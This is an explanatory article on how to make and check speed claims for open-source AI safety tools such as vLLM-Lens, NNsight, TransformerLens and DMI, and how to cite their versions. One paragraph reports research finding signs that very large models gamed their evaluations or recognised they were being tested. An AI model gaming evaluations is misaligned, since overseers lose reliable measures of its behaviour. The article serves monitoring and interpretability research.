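# Reproducible timings and software citation for open-source AI safety tools

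## Safety tools, timing claims and software citation: the basics

Open-source AI safety software is code that anyone may read, run and modify, and that researchers and engineers use to examine, test or restrain AI systems. Developers often publish it with a timing claim, which states how long the program takes, how much it processes per second or how much faster it is than another program. Examples include "8 times faster" than a rival and "under 0.1 milliseconds" per check. Researchers who use the software have to name it in their papers. Software citation means naming it in a way that credits the developers and identifies the program, and ideally the version, that produced the results.

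### Four kinds of safety tool

An interpretability library lets researchers save a neural network's activations, the many intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, or alter them during the computation. Researchers can use saved activations to train a probe, a small classifier for detecting, for example, signs of lying. Altering activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction is called steering.

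TransformerLens, NNsight and vLLM-Lens are three such libraries. Until its third version, TransformerLens reimplemented every model architecture in its own code, whereas NNsight works on the original code. According to *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), reimplementation gives every model the same interface but can introduce small numerical differences, while using the original code preserves the model's exact behaviour but keeps each architecture's own naming. vLLM-Lens is a plug-in for vLLM, a high-speed engine for running language models. Its developer, Alan Cooney, acknowledges in *vLLM-lens* that it gives up some flexibility for speed, since users who want to reach other parts of the model have to edit the source.

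Evaluation frameworks put a model through a set of test tasks and grade the answers. The best-known example from a government body is the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, in which an evaluation has a dataset of samples, one or more "solvers" that get an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades it. Inspect comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

A neural network verifier takes a network and a property from the user, and tries either to prove mathematically that the network has the property or to find a counterexample. The property might be that no image within a small distance of a given one will receive a different label. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the annual contest between verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Speed affects the scores through time limits. A correct proof or counterexample earns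 ten points, and a verifier that runs out of time earns none.

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as email or a command line. Runtime guards work while the agent is in use. The policy engine described in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) intercepts each action before it happens and checks it against written rules. This check delays every action, so guard developers have a reason to advertise how short the delay is.

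### What happens when a language model runs

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the program sends tokens through all the layers of the network, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token. To generate an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. It repeats this, one pass per token, until the model produces a stop token or the answer reaches a length limit.

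Chatbot users see a pause before the first word, and then the rest of the text appears steadily, a little at a time. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* (2025) starts from the observation that the model has to process the entire prompt before it can produce anything. Engineers call the prompt stage prefill and the token-by-token stage decode.

Both stages normally run on GPUs, chips that do thousands of multiplications at once but have to fetch the numbers from memory first. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a February 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why the stages differ in speed. In prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together, in matrix multiplications large enough to keep it busy. In decode, it processes only one token per sequence in each pass, so there is little arithmetic to do and the GPU spends its time moving data out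 of memory.

The usual remedy is to process several inputs in the same pass. The number of inputs is the batch size. The blog post *continuous batching* gives an example with a model whose weights, the numbers fixed in training, take up 26 gigabytes. Each decode step reads all 26 gigabytes whether it serves one sequence or 32. Suppose the GPU's memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second. One step then takes 26 ÷ 2,000 = 0.013 seconds, which allows about 77 tokens per second for a single sequence and about 2,460 for a batch of 32. Real gains are smaller because the GPU must also read separate data for each sequence, but this is why batch size can outweigh every other difference between two programs.

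Requests rarely finish together, though. Hugging Face's *Continuous batching* documentation page gives an example with one request of up to 512 tokens and two of up to 32. Static batching, the older method, keeps the batch together until its longest request finishes. If all three requests run to their limits, the batch occupies 3 × 512 = 1,536 token slots, but only 576 (37.5%) produce useful tokens. Continuous batching removes each request as soon as it finishes and puts a waiting one in its place.

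Serving engines such as vLLM combine this with other techniques. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* lists paged attention and prefix caching among the main ones. The model keeps a cache of results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Paged attention stores that cache in small blocks instead of one long stretch per request, so more requests fit on a GPU. Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text share the work of processing it.

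Most researchers load open models through Hugging Face Transformers, a general library. In an older edition of its documentation, Hugging Face described Transformers as a framework for model development that did not aim to be a production-ready inference engine, and credited continuous batching for the efficiency of engines like vLLM. *vLLM-Lens* puts the resulting efficiency gap at roughly a factor of ten.

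The gap between vLLM and Transformers is not fixed. Transformers now offers continuous batching too, but users have to call a separate function to get it. In July 2026, Mellor and Lysandre (2026) announced in *Native-speed vLLM transformers modeling backend* that Transformers' own model code, when run by vLLM, is as fast as vLLM's custom versions for many architectures. "Faster than Transformers" therefore means little unless readers know which version of Transformers the developers used and how they ran it.

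The techniques that make an engine fast also make activations harder to collect. Goodfire's engineers found that the engine they used, SGLang, joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and splits long prompts across several passes, so extra code has to match each activation to its text. For years it was simpler to generate text with vLLM and then reload the model in Transformers to read its activations. vLLM-Lens exists largely to remove that second step.

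### Why speed matters to safety research

Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to concepts a person can recognise. Goodfire says tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful autoencoder for small models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

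Goodfire takes 100 tokens per second as a round figure for a naive set-up. At that rate:

- 3,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 100 tokens per second = 30,000,000 seconds
- 30,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 347 days

The post calls this "over a year", but it is a little under one. Ten million tokens, enough for a small model, would take 28 hours at the same rate, so a slow tool is inconvenient for small models but makes work on large ones impractical. Goodfire's modified engine reached 14,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, the larger job takes about 60 hours on one such machine, or six hours on ten.

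Studies confined to small models can miss behaviour found in larger ones. The vLLM-Lens developers cite work by Read and colleagues, who found signs that a 750-billion-parameter model was gaming its evaluation and that a trillion-parameter model was aware of being evaluated, but did not find the same in smaller models. The developers say other interpretability tools did not support models of that size, could not spread them over several machines or were prohibitively slow. Slow tools also limit how many samples a researcher can run, which makes results less certain.

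The fastest tool is not right for every study. vLLM-Lens reads and alters only the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to, and its developers recommend NNsight or TransformerLens for some other uses. On a small model with a few hundred prompts, a slower, more flexible library may well save the researcher more time.

### The terms of a timing claim

The *workload* is the exact task that someone times: the model, the inputs, the input and output lengths, and what the program computes or saves. Goodfire's workload was to run 3 billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking in prefill only and save the activations of one layer. Generating 3 billion new tokens with the same model would be a different and much slower workload.

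The *baseline* is the program or configuration that the new program is compared with. The *speedup* is the baseline's time divided by the new program's time on the same workload, so a job that falls from 80 minutes to 10 has a speedup of 8. Goodfire's figures show how much the speedup depends on the baseline. The six-hour run is about 1,400 times faster than a baseline of 100 tokens per second, and about 28 times faster than what Goodfire calls a more naive approach on the same hardware, which would have taken "closer to a week". The workload and the new program are the same in both comparisons. Most of the larger figure comes from comparing ten machines with a single slow stream.

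*Throughput* is work completed per unit of time, such as tokens per second, and *latency* is the time that one request takes. In the 26-gigabyte example, a 200-token answer takes 2.6 seconds whether it runs alone or alongside 31 others, so running all 32 together raises throughput 32-fold without changing latency. Someone extracting activations overnight cares about throughput, while a runtime guard needs low latency.

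Latency varies from one request to the next, so developers usually report percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the p50 latency, and 99% finish within the p99. Microsoft reports a p99 latency of under 0.1 milliseconds for its policy engine. This means that at least 990 of every 1,000 checks finish within 0.1 milliseconds, but the other ten could take any length of time.

The *conditions* of a measurement are everything besides the program's own code that can change the result: the hardware, the versions of other software, the settings, and whatever else the machine was doing at the time.

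### Versions, and how papers name them

Developers change their programs constantly, so a particular state of the code is identified by its commit or release. A *commit* is one recorded state, named by a long hexadecimal hash. A *release* is a state that the developers publish under a version number. For example, release 1.1.0 of vLLM-Lens corresponds to the commit whose hash begins c6b3ab29, and the package index that distributes it keeps a signed record of the connection. Commits far outnumber releases. The vLLM developers count 561 commits in release 0.27.0 alone, so "a recent vLLM" could mean any of several hundred slightly different programs.

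Two versions of a tool can produce different results. In April 2026, the maintainer of TransformerLens announced a new way of loading models, which wraps Hugging Face's model code instead of reimplementing it (Larson 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). The new loader also leaves a model's weights unchanged, whereas the old one adjusted them by default. A researcher who switches to the new loader without noticing this may get different activations from the same model and prompt.

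Dumas describes a smaller change in Transformers that did more harm. From version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly instead of inside a container. Code that had taken the first item out of the container now took only the activations for the first text in the batch, with no error message. According to Dumas, this caused bugs in many interpretability experiments.

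How a paper names software matters to anyone who wants to check it. To *cite* a program is to list it in the references with its authors, a date and a way to find it. A *software mention* is any naming of a program in the paper's text, whether or not the program is in the reference list. A *link* is only a web address, and what it leads to may change after the paper is published. Dumas's paper has all three. It cites TransformerLens by its authors' names and links to its own repository in a footnote, both without a version. The only version number it gives is 4.54, in a passing mention of Transformers, for which the reference list has a conference paper from 2020.

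A timing applies to one version of a program, and a citation can include that version's number. The vLLM-Lens developers timed their tool against NNsight 0.6.3 and noted that a faster version of NNsight was coming. By 23 November 2026, NNsight had reached release 0.8.4. On the package page, NNsight's developers ask users to cite a 2024 paper and don't suggest a version number. A reader who follows that citation and repeats the comparison with the current package will be timing a different version from the one in the claim. If the citation includes the version number 0.6.3, the reader can install that release and test the claim.

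## What a timing claim says: the task, the baseline and the ratio

A reader who wants to repeat a comparison needs the right version of the rival program and a description of what the developers ran. To check a claim such as "ten times faster", the reader needs to know the workload, the baseline, the settings of both programs and the quantity used to calculate the ratio. The quantity is easy to overlook, but the same two programs can have different ratios for throughput, the latency of a single request, and *overhead*, the extra time or lost throughput from saving activations.

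### The vLLM-Lens comparison

In April 2026, the vLLM-Lens developers announced that their plug-in was 8.1 times faster than Transformers, 10.6 times faster than NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. The task was to generate 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022, and to save one layer's residual stream for every token. The prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. The developers also found vLLM-Lens about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving anything.

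All the tools ran the same task, so readers can divide one of these ratios by another. For every minute vLLM-Lens took, Transformers took 8.1 minutes and TransformerLens took 44.8, so TransformerLens took 44.8 ÷ 8.1 ≈ 5.5 times as long as Transformers.

| Program | Time if vLLM-Lens takes 1 | Time if Transformers takes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, saving nothing | about 0.8 | about 0.10 |
| vLLM-Lens | 1 | 0.12 |
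| Transformers | 8.1 | 1 |
| NNsight 0.6.3 on vLLM | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 | 5.5 |

Most of the 8.1-fold speedup comes from vLLM, which alone was about ten times faster than Transformers. The plug-in slows vLLM a little to provide the activations.

NNsight also ran on vLLM, yet it took 1.3 times as long as Transformers, so something other than the engine must have slowed it down. The vLLM-Lens developers mostly blame problems that a pending change to NNsight addressed. In their provisional experiment, the changed version was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long with the model split over four. The figure of 10.6 therefore reflects a fault in one release of NNsight more than the library's design. To their credit, the developers mention the pending change in their opening summary.

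The vLLM-Lens paper acknowledges that the results may be biased because the team tuned vLLM-Lens on Isambard, the same cluster they used for the test. It also discloses that they did not test NNsight's option of running experiments on a remote server. However, the paper argues that a uniform task understates what the plug-in can do, because vLLM-Lens can steer some samples, probe others and simply question the rest in one batch.

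The vLLM-Lens developers also explain how they set the batch size. vLLM sets it automatically, and vLLM-Lens inherits this. For Transformers and TransformerLens, the developers started at 512 and halved it until the run fit in the GPU's memory. This is much fairer than running the other libraries at a batch size of 1, but the search is coarse. A library with room for 250 prompts would fail at 256 and run at 128. When the GPU spends most of its time reading weights, that could nearly double the library's running time.

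The developers do not report times in seconds for this test, how often they ran it, which GPU they used, which layer they read or which batch sizes their search found. Of the three tools they compared theirs with, they give a version number only for NNsight. The most serious omission is the length of the completions. Generating 16 tokens per prompt is a very different workload from generating 500, and the tools' relative speeds could differ between the two. The developers say they used default settings for all libraries. If that included the length limit, the tools may not have generated the same amount of text.

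Their second test is easier to check. They ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each. This took 1 minute 58 seconds with Gemma 3 27B on one machine, and 4 minutes 26 seconds with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 on four machines. They couldn't calculate a speedup because NNsight on vLLM ran out of memory in this kind of set-up. But anyone with similar machines can check the times by running the same evaluation, whereas checking a bare ratio would mean running both programs.

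### A test in which TransformerLens keeps up

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, got a very different result for TransformerLens. They timed it against NNsight and two smaller libraries, baukit and pyvene, on *activation patching*. In this technique, a researcher copies activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another, to find out which parts of the network affect the answer. The workload was a single batch of 32 short sentences, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed the loading of the model separately. All times are in seconds:

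| Model | Loading, TransformerLens | Loading, NNsight | Patching, TransformerLens | Patching, NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 8.99 | 3.53 | 0.205 | 0.073 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.56 | 6.35 | 0.208 | 0.227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.63 | 5.99 | 0.332 | 0.335 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the two libraries took about the same time. Baukit and pyvene, which add hooks to the original model code and so come close to plain Transformers, took 0.352 and 0.348 seconds. TransformerLens was slightly faster than a near-equivalent of Transformers in this test, but 5.5 times slower than Transformers in the vLLM-Lens test.

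Both results can be right because they time different tasks. Patching a batch of prompts involves only prefill, where the large matrix multiplications take about the same time whichever library is used. Generating completions also involves decode, where any extra work the library does between multiplications adds time for every new token.

Memory probably matters too. OPT-30B's weights fill about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, before the model processes any prompts. Poupart (2025) found in *TDHook* that TransformerLens needs extra memory to convert a model to its own format and copes poorly with growing model size. In a test that lets each library use the largest batch that fits, a library that needs more memory runs smaller batches and produces fewer tokens per pass. Without the batch sizes, nobody can tell how much of the 5.5 this accounts for.

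The NNsight paper also reports a time for OPT-30B, the model in the vLLM-Lens test, but for a different workload. NNsight took 0.913 seconds to patch one batch of 32 prompts. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take about 29 seconds, but that doesn't show how long 1,000 completions would take. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also used a different NNsight setup, which did not run on vLLM.

In their summary of the results, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the libraries comparable on all three models and advise researchers to choose by features and ease of use. The only exception they mention there is that TransformerLens is slow to load, but it also took 2.8 times as long as NNsight to do the patching on GPT2-XL.

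That omitted result may help to explain the vLLM-Lens figures. Gemma-7B has over five times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion, yet TransformerLens took almost exactly the same time on both. NNsight took three times as long on Gemma-7B as on GPT2-XL. A fixed overhead of roughly 0.2 seconds per pass would produce this pattern, because only the larger model does enough arithmetic to hide it. A single step of text generation would also do too little arithmetic to hide it. This is only a guess from three models, and the GPT2-XL time for TransformerLens varied more between measurements than any other patching time in the table.

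The ratio also depends heavily on whether the timing includes loading. For one batch on Llama-3.1-8B, loading and patching together take 21.0 seconds with TransformerLens and 6.3 with NNsight, a ratio of 3.3. For a thousand batches, the totals are about 353 and 341 seconds, a ratio of 1.03, and a developer could quote either ratio from the same table.

Citations can also overstate a timing claim. Dumas cites this analysis as showing that NNsight "matches or exceeds TransformerLens speed while using less memory". The table has no memory figures, and NNsight took 9% longer than TransformerLens on Gemma-7B.

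### Overhead, throughput and latency

The largest ratios often come from dividing one overhead by another. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes DMI-Lib, a tool that copies activations off the GPU without pausing the model. Their project later compared the tool, under the shorter name DMI, with a feature built into vLLM that saves *hidden states*, the residual-stream values between layers. Both ran the prefill stage of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on one A100 GPU. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* gives the share of throughput lost with each tool. The last two columns here are calculated from those shares, and the final one assumes that both tools had the same baseline.

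| Batch size | Throughput lost, DMI | Throughput lost, vLLM's feature | Ratio of losses | Throughput advantage of DMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 20.4% | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 10.7% | 34.9% | 3.3 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 6.9% | 40.1% | 5.8 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 2.4% | 41.1% | 17.1 | 1.66 |
| 32 | 2.7% | 41.7% | 15.4 | 1.67 |

ProjectDMX's headline is "15-17x Lower Overhead", which holds at batch sizes 16 and 32. That ratio applies only to overhead, not to total running time. At batch size 32, DMI processes 23,995 tokens per second and the baseline processes 14,833, so DMI is 1.62 times faster. At that ratio, a job that takes 17 hours with the baseline would take about 10.5 hours with DMI.

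If DMI loses a share *a* of the throughput and vLLM's feature loses a share *b*, the ratio of losses is *b* ÷ *a*, and the throughput advantage is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*). As *a* approaches zero, the ratio of losses grows without limit, but the throughput advantage cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *b*). At batch size 32 that limit is 1 ÷ 0.583 ≈ 1.72, so even a tool with no overhead would have only 1.72 times the throughput of vLLM's feature.

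Dividing by a very small number also magnifies measurement errors. The published figures make it possible to work backwards to the speed of vLLM before either tool slowed it down:

- From DMI's figures: 23,995 ÷ 0.973 ≈ 24,660 tokens per second
- From the figures for vLLM's feature: 14,833 ÷ 0.583 ≈ 25,440 tokens per second

These baselines differ by about 3%, which is more than DMI's loss. Against the higher baseline, DMI would lose 5.7% instead of 2.7%, and the ratio of losses would fall from 15.4 to 7.3. The throughput advantage would still be 1.62.

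Overhead is still the right quantity for some readers. A company that already serves a model with vLLM, and wants to add monitoring without losing capacity, would need about 3% more GPUs with DMI and about 72% more with vLLM's feature. It can work this out from the two overhead percentages and doesn't need the ratio between them.

The word "overhead" can be ambiguous. Yu and colleagues also tested NNsight on an H100 GPU, with 500 requests from each of two chat datasets. Compared with plain Transformers, NNsight's average overhead was 39.1% when it saved about 40 tensors (arrays of numbers) per pass, and 62.3% when it saved 224 to 280. An overhead of 62.3% makes the job 1.6 times as long if it means added time, but about 2.7 times as long (1 ÷ 0.377) if it means lost throughput. Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues report overheads above 500%, which are possible only for added time, but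 the chart of the smaller test in ProjectDMX's *DMI* plots throughput relative to plain Transformers.

The overheads above 500% belong to DMI-Lib itself. Yu and colleagues report in their abstract that it adds 0.4% to 6.8% in offline batch processing. When they ran only prefill, where the model produces activations fastest, and saved everything they could from 325 places, the overhead was 575% to 726% because the connection between the GPU and main memory could not carry the data fast enough.

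Latency and throughput can also produce two very different speedups for one model. In August 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, released a library called interp-engine. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, puts its throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash at "over 40x" that of Transformers. He also reports that interp-engine finished a generation with the same model "~7x faster" while running an interpretability method called Jacobian Lens. Lin gives the full results in a separate file. The two figures can both be true if the first comes from many requests at once and the second from a single request, since interp-engine runs on vLLM by default and vLLM gains most from large batches. If so, someone who studies one conversation at a time should expect a speedup of about 7x.

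The speedups over Transformers reported for interp-engine (40 times) and vLLM-Lens (8.1 times) can't be used to compare the two libraries, because they were measured with different models and tasks, and perhaps different versions of Transformers. Dividing one by the other would make interp-engine about five times faster than vLLM-Lens. A lead that large is implausible on the same workload, since both libraries run on vLLM and vLLM-Lens was only about 20% slower than vLLM alone.

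### Equal work and equal outputs

A speedup is a fair comparison only if both programs did the same work. The programs in the DMI comparison did different amounts, although ProjectDMX calls the set-up "matched". According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM's feature saved 37 tensors per request, while DMI captured tensors at about 438 points in every forward pass. DMI captured about 13 times as much data per token.

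DMI won despite having the harder task, so the claim that it is faster holds, but it is unknown how much faster it would be if it also saved only hidden states. Neither run included the time needed to store the data, and someone who wants to keep all of DMI's data will have 13 times as much to write to disk. In a separate test that saved only hidden states and the model's output scores, Yu and colleagues found that writing to a database on disk lengthened DMI-Lib's run from 384 to 403 seconds.

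The same tool can do different amounts of work depending on its settings. The vLLM-Hook library can save activations for every token of a prompt or for the last token only. IBM's *vLLM Hook* describes the last-token mode as much quicker, with a latency that does not grow with prompt length. This is a real saving for a probe that reads only the last token, but it would be meaningless as a speedup over a tool that saves every token.

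For their main tests, Yu and colleagues first compared all the methods on hidden states and output scores, which every method can save. They then ran a second comparison at seven points in each layer, using only the tools flexible enough to reach them. This split is useful because a researcher who needs only hidden states can rely on the first set of results.

The vLLM-Lens test is less clear on this point. Its developers asked every library for one layer's activations, but "native" Transformers can get them either through its built-in option, which returns the hidden states of all layers, or through a hook, which can save just one. The choice affects memory as well as time. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the built-in option ran out of memory at a batch size of 64. vLLM-Lens also does some work that the other libraries may skip. According to *vLLM-Lens*, the tool moves the activations to main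 memory and compresses them without loss.

The programs being compared should also produce the same outputs, since an error can make a program faster. Lin reports that Neuronpedia checked interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability libraries, and that the team found several incorrect outputs in the other libraries and helped to fix them. Without such a check, either program in a timing comparison could be producing wrong outputs.

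Yu and colleagues tested whether DMI-Lib's hooks change a model's output by running a small Qwen3 model with and without each hook. Most hooks left the output identical to the last bit. Some did not, including those that read the attention queries and keys when the model used 16-bit numbers. To save a value, the hook forces the GPU to write it to memory in 16 bits, whereas the optimised program would have kept it at higher precision. With 32-bit numbers, these differences disappeared.

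The vLLM-Lens developers do not mention comparing outputs, which would have taken some care for their workload. If the libraries pick tokens at random, two correct programs will produce different completions, sometimes of different lengths. Developers can avoid this by making every library choose the most probable token each time and generate a fixed number of tokens. Alternatively, they could give every library the same finished text and compare only the activations. They would also have to account for the weight changes that the older TransformerLens loader makes by default.

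### Default or tuned settings for rivals

Developers know their own program better than anyone else's. When they time a rival program, they can leave it at its default settings or try to make it as fast as possible.

One reason to compare libraries at their default settings is that most people use them. A researcher who installs two libraries wants to know which will finish first without a week of adjustments, and a comparison of defaults answers that. The rule is also simple to state and repeat. Tuning has no clear end point, and developers who say they tuned a rival library might have spent only ten minutes on it.

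A program's default settings reflect what it is for. vLLM, built for serving, chooses a batch size automatically, while Transformers leaves the choice to the user. Developers who left Transformers at a batch size of 1 could therefore greatly inflate their speedup, even if every number they published was correct. A developer's own defaults aren't neutral either, since they may reflect months of work on the test machine.

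As a compromise, the vLLM-Lens developers kept every default except the batch size, which was the most important setting to change. Transformers still ran noticeably slower than it could have if they used its ordinary generation function, and they do not mention turning on continuous batching.

Yu and colleagues went further and improved a baseline themselves. They replaced the standard generation function in Transformers with their own loop and tried to compile the model for speed. This became their strongest baseline, with an average overhead of 29.1% for hidden states and output scores, against 39.1% for NNsight and 1.9% for DMI-Lib. Because DMI-Lib is faster than even this improved version, it is harder to argue that its advantage comes from weak baselines. However, ordinary users of Transformers do not have that code, and Yu and colleagues do not mention optimizing NNsight in a similar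 way.

Poupart timed his library, TDHook, on examples from its competitors' documentation. These competitors include NNsight, TransformerLens and Captum, a widely used library for explaining which parts of an input influenced a model's output. For each, he reproduced the "Get Started" example in TDHook and checked that the results were consistent. The one exception he reports is that he could not exactly reproduce the saving of activations in TransformerLens, because that library modifies the model. He timed preparation and computation separately, and ran more than a hundred variations of random seed, model size, batch size and other parameters.

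When a benchmark uses an example written by the rival tool's developers, they can hardly object that it misuses their library or was chosen to embarrass them. Varying the example also makes it harder to hide an unfavourable batch size. In Poupart's tests, TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum on the integrated gradients method. Poupart explains that Captum is slower because it computes gradients for one output value at a time, which keeps its memory use low. A user who is short of memory might therefore prefer Captum.

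Introductory examples are meant to be short and easy to follow, though, so a library that does well on them may still struggle with a trillion-parameter model. NNsight's example in Poupart's benchmark was a simple intervention, which would not have exposed the problem that made NNsight 0.6.3 so slow at generating text on vLLM.

Before publishing a timing comparison, developers can ask the people who wrote the rival tool for a configuration, since they are the best judges of its settings. The vLLM-Lens developers came close to this when they tried the pending version of NNsight. On one GPU, the released version of NNsight was 10.6 times slower than vLLM-Lens and the pending version was no slower, so whether there was a speedup to report depended on the baseline. They were right to publish both results, because someone choosing a library in April 2026 needed the comparison with the released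 version, and someone deciding whether NNsight's design was inherently slow needed the comparison with the pending one.

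## How to take the measurement and summarise it

Even with a fair workload and baseline, developers can get a wrong speedup by reading the clock at the wrong moment or by timing each program only once. *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) shows 50 runs of one benchmark that ranged from 61.2 to 77.4 Tflop/s (trillions of arithmetic operations per second). The fastest run was 26% faster than the slowest, so someone who timed two identical programs once each on a machine like that could have reported a 26% speedup. Variation on this scale wouldn't overturn vLLM-Lens's 8.1-fold lead over Transformers, but it could create or hide the 20% slowdown that its developers found against plain vLLM.

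### Where the clock starts and stops

A timing can include loading the model, compiling code for the GPU, moving the inputs there, the computation itself, copying the results back and writing them to disk. It should include every stage the user has to wait for. Loading can take up most of the total time for a single batch but very little of it for a thousand, so developers should time each stage separately, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did.

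For a tool that saves activations, the job ends when the researcher can use them, which may be some time after the model has finished. With DMI-Lib, for example, a timer stopped at the last token can leave out the time needed to finish copying activations off the GPU.

Developers also have to choose between wall-clock time and CPU time. Bailey (2009) asked scientists about this in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, and most preferred elapsed wall-clock time, if possible on a machine that nobody else was using. CPU time counts only the time the processor spends on the program, so it can leave out long waits for a disk. It is also a poor measure of a program that does most of its work on a GPU.

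### Waiting for the GPU

A Python program queues work for the GPU and usually carries on before the GPU has finished. Suppose a decode step keeps the GPU busy for 13 milliseconds, as in the earlier 26-gigabyte example, and Python needs 0.1 milliseconds to queue it. If the developer reads the clock straight after the call, the step will seem 130 times faster than it is.

The remedy is to make the program wait until the GPU is idle, both before starting the clock and before stopping it. In PyTorch, which most of these tools are built on, the command is `torch.cuda.synchronize()`. Without the first wait, the measured time would include work left over from the previous run.

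Forgetting to wait for the GPU affects some tools more than others. A library that moves activations to main memory has to wait for them anyway, so its time will be roughly right, but one that leaves them on the GPU may return early and look much faster.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a benchmark for AI-written GPU code, lists this mistake as a common cause of falsely short times. In one variant, the program runs its work in one GPU queue while the timer measures another.

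The lab also found dozens of tasks that took only microseconds on an H100. Starting any job on a GPU takes a small, fixed amount of time, which can obscure the difference between good and bad code in tasks this short. The lab enlarged these tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

Enlarging the task is right for comparing the code that does the arithmetic, but not for a researcher who runs short prompts through a small model, because the fixed overhead is part of their wait.

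### Warm-up, order and repetition

The first few runs are often slow because the program is still compiling code, reserving memory and choosing the fastest routines. Developers should leave these warm-up runs out of the summary if users will normally run the program many times, and include them if users will run it once. Either way, they should report the number of warm-up runs and save their times.

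Warm-up runs can also distort a comparison. If the warm-up and the timed run use the same prompts, prefix caching may let vLLM skip most of the prefill while Transformers repeats all of it. Developers can avoid this by using new prompts of the same length for each run, or by turning off prefix caching.

Running all of one program's trials before the other's can also bias the comparison, because GPUs can slow down as they heat up and the load from other people's jobs on a shared cluster changes. Bailey's satirical list of ways to mislead readers includes timing your own program on a dedicated machine and its rival on a busy one. A developer could accidentally do the same by running one program at night and the other in the morning. Running both programs in each round, in random order, exposes them to similar conditions.

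A run that generates 1,000 completions is one measurement of that workload, not 1,000. Repeating the measurement means running the whole task again, preferably after restarting the program, since some choices the program makes at start-up stay fixed until it stops. This can be slow with a large model, because two copies may not fit on the GPU together and each program has to reload the model for its turn.

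Here is the whole procedure in pseudocode:

```
for round in 1..10:
    for program in random_order(new, baseline):
        start program and load the model
        run the warm-up prompts and log their times
        wait until the GPU is idle
        t0 = wall_clock()
        output = program.run(workload)
        wait until the GPU is idle and all activations are saved
        t1 = wall_clock()
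        check output against a reference stored elsewhere
        log round, program, t1 - t0
        stop program
```

Developers should publish the log, including every raw time. Bailey describes a paper on a defence application in which a chart seemed to show a parallel computer beating an older type of supercomputer at nearly every problem size. But the paper's table gave times for six sizes, and the older machine was faster at five. At the smallest size it took 16 seconds, against 8 minutes 18 seconds for the parallel computer. It was slower only at the largest size, where its time was extrapolated from a smaller run.

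### From raw times to a speedup

Suppose that ten rounds give these times, in seconds:

- New program: 10.1, 10.3, 9.9, 10.2, 10.0, 10.4, 10.1, 10.2, 13.0, 10.0
- Baseline: 15.2, 15.6, 14.9, 15.3, 15.1, 15.5, 15.0, 15.4, 15.3, 15.2

| | New program | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.15 | 15.25 |
| Fastest and slowest run | 9.9 and 13.0 | 14.9 and 15.6 |
| Mean | 10.42 | 15.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.92 | 0.22 |
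| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 9.76 to 11.08 | 15.09 to 15.41 |

The standard deviation measures how far the runs typically lie from their mean. For the new program, it would be 0.16 seconds instead of 0.92 without the 13-second run. That run also raises the mean by 0.29 seconds but the median by only 0.05. Developers should look for the cause of such a run, not quietly delete it. If the program occasionally pauses to free memory, users will have slow runs too.

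A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs pin down the mean. If developers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true mean. The usual formula is

mean ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of runs and *t* is a factor from a statistical table, 2.26 for ten runs. For the new program this gives 10.42 ± 0.66. Because of the square root, halving the width takes about four times as many runs.

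The lower end of that interval, 9.76 seconds, is below the fastest run, a sign that the formula doesn't suit the data. With so few runs, the formula relies on the times following a roughly symmetrical bell curve. An interval for the median doesn't need that assumption. With ten independent runs, the range from the second-fastest to the second-slowest misses the true median only if at least nine runs fall on the same side of it, which has a 22 in 1,024 chance of happening, or about 2%. For the new program, this range is 10.0 to 10.4 seconds.

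The speedup is 15.25 ÷ 10.42 ≈ 1.46 using the means and 15.25 ÷ 10.15 ≈ 1.50 using the medians. The medians better describe a typical run, but the means are better for predicting how long a large job will take, because slow runs add to the total.

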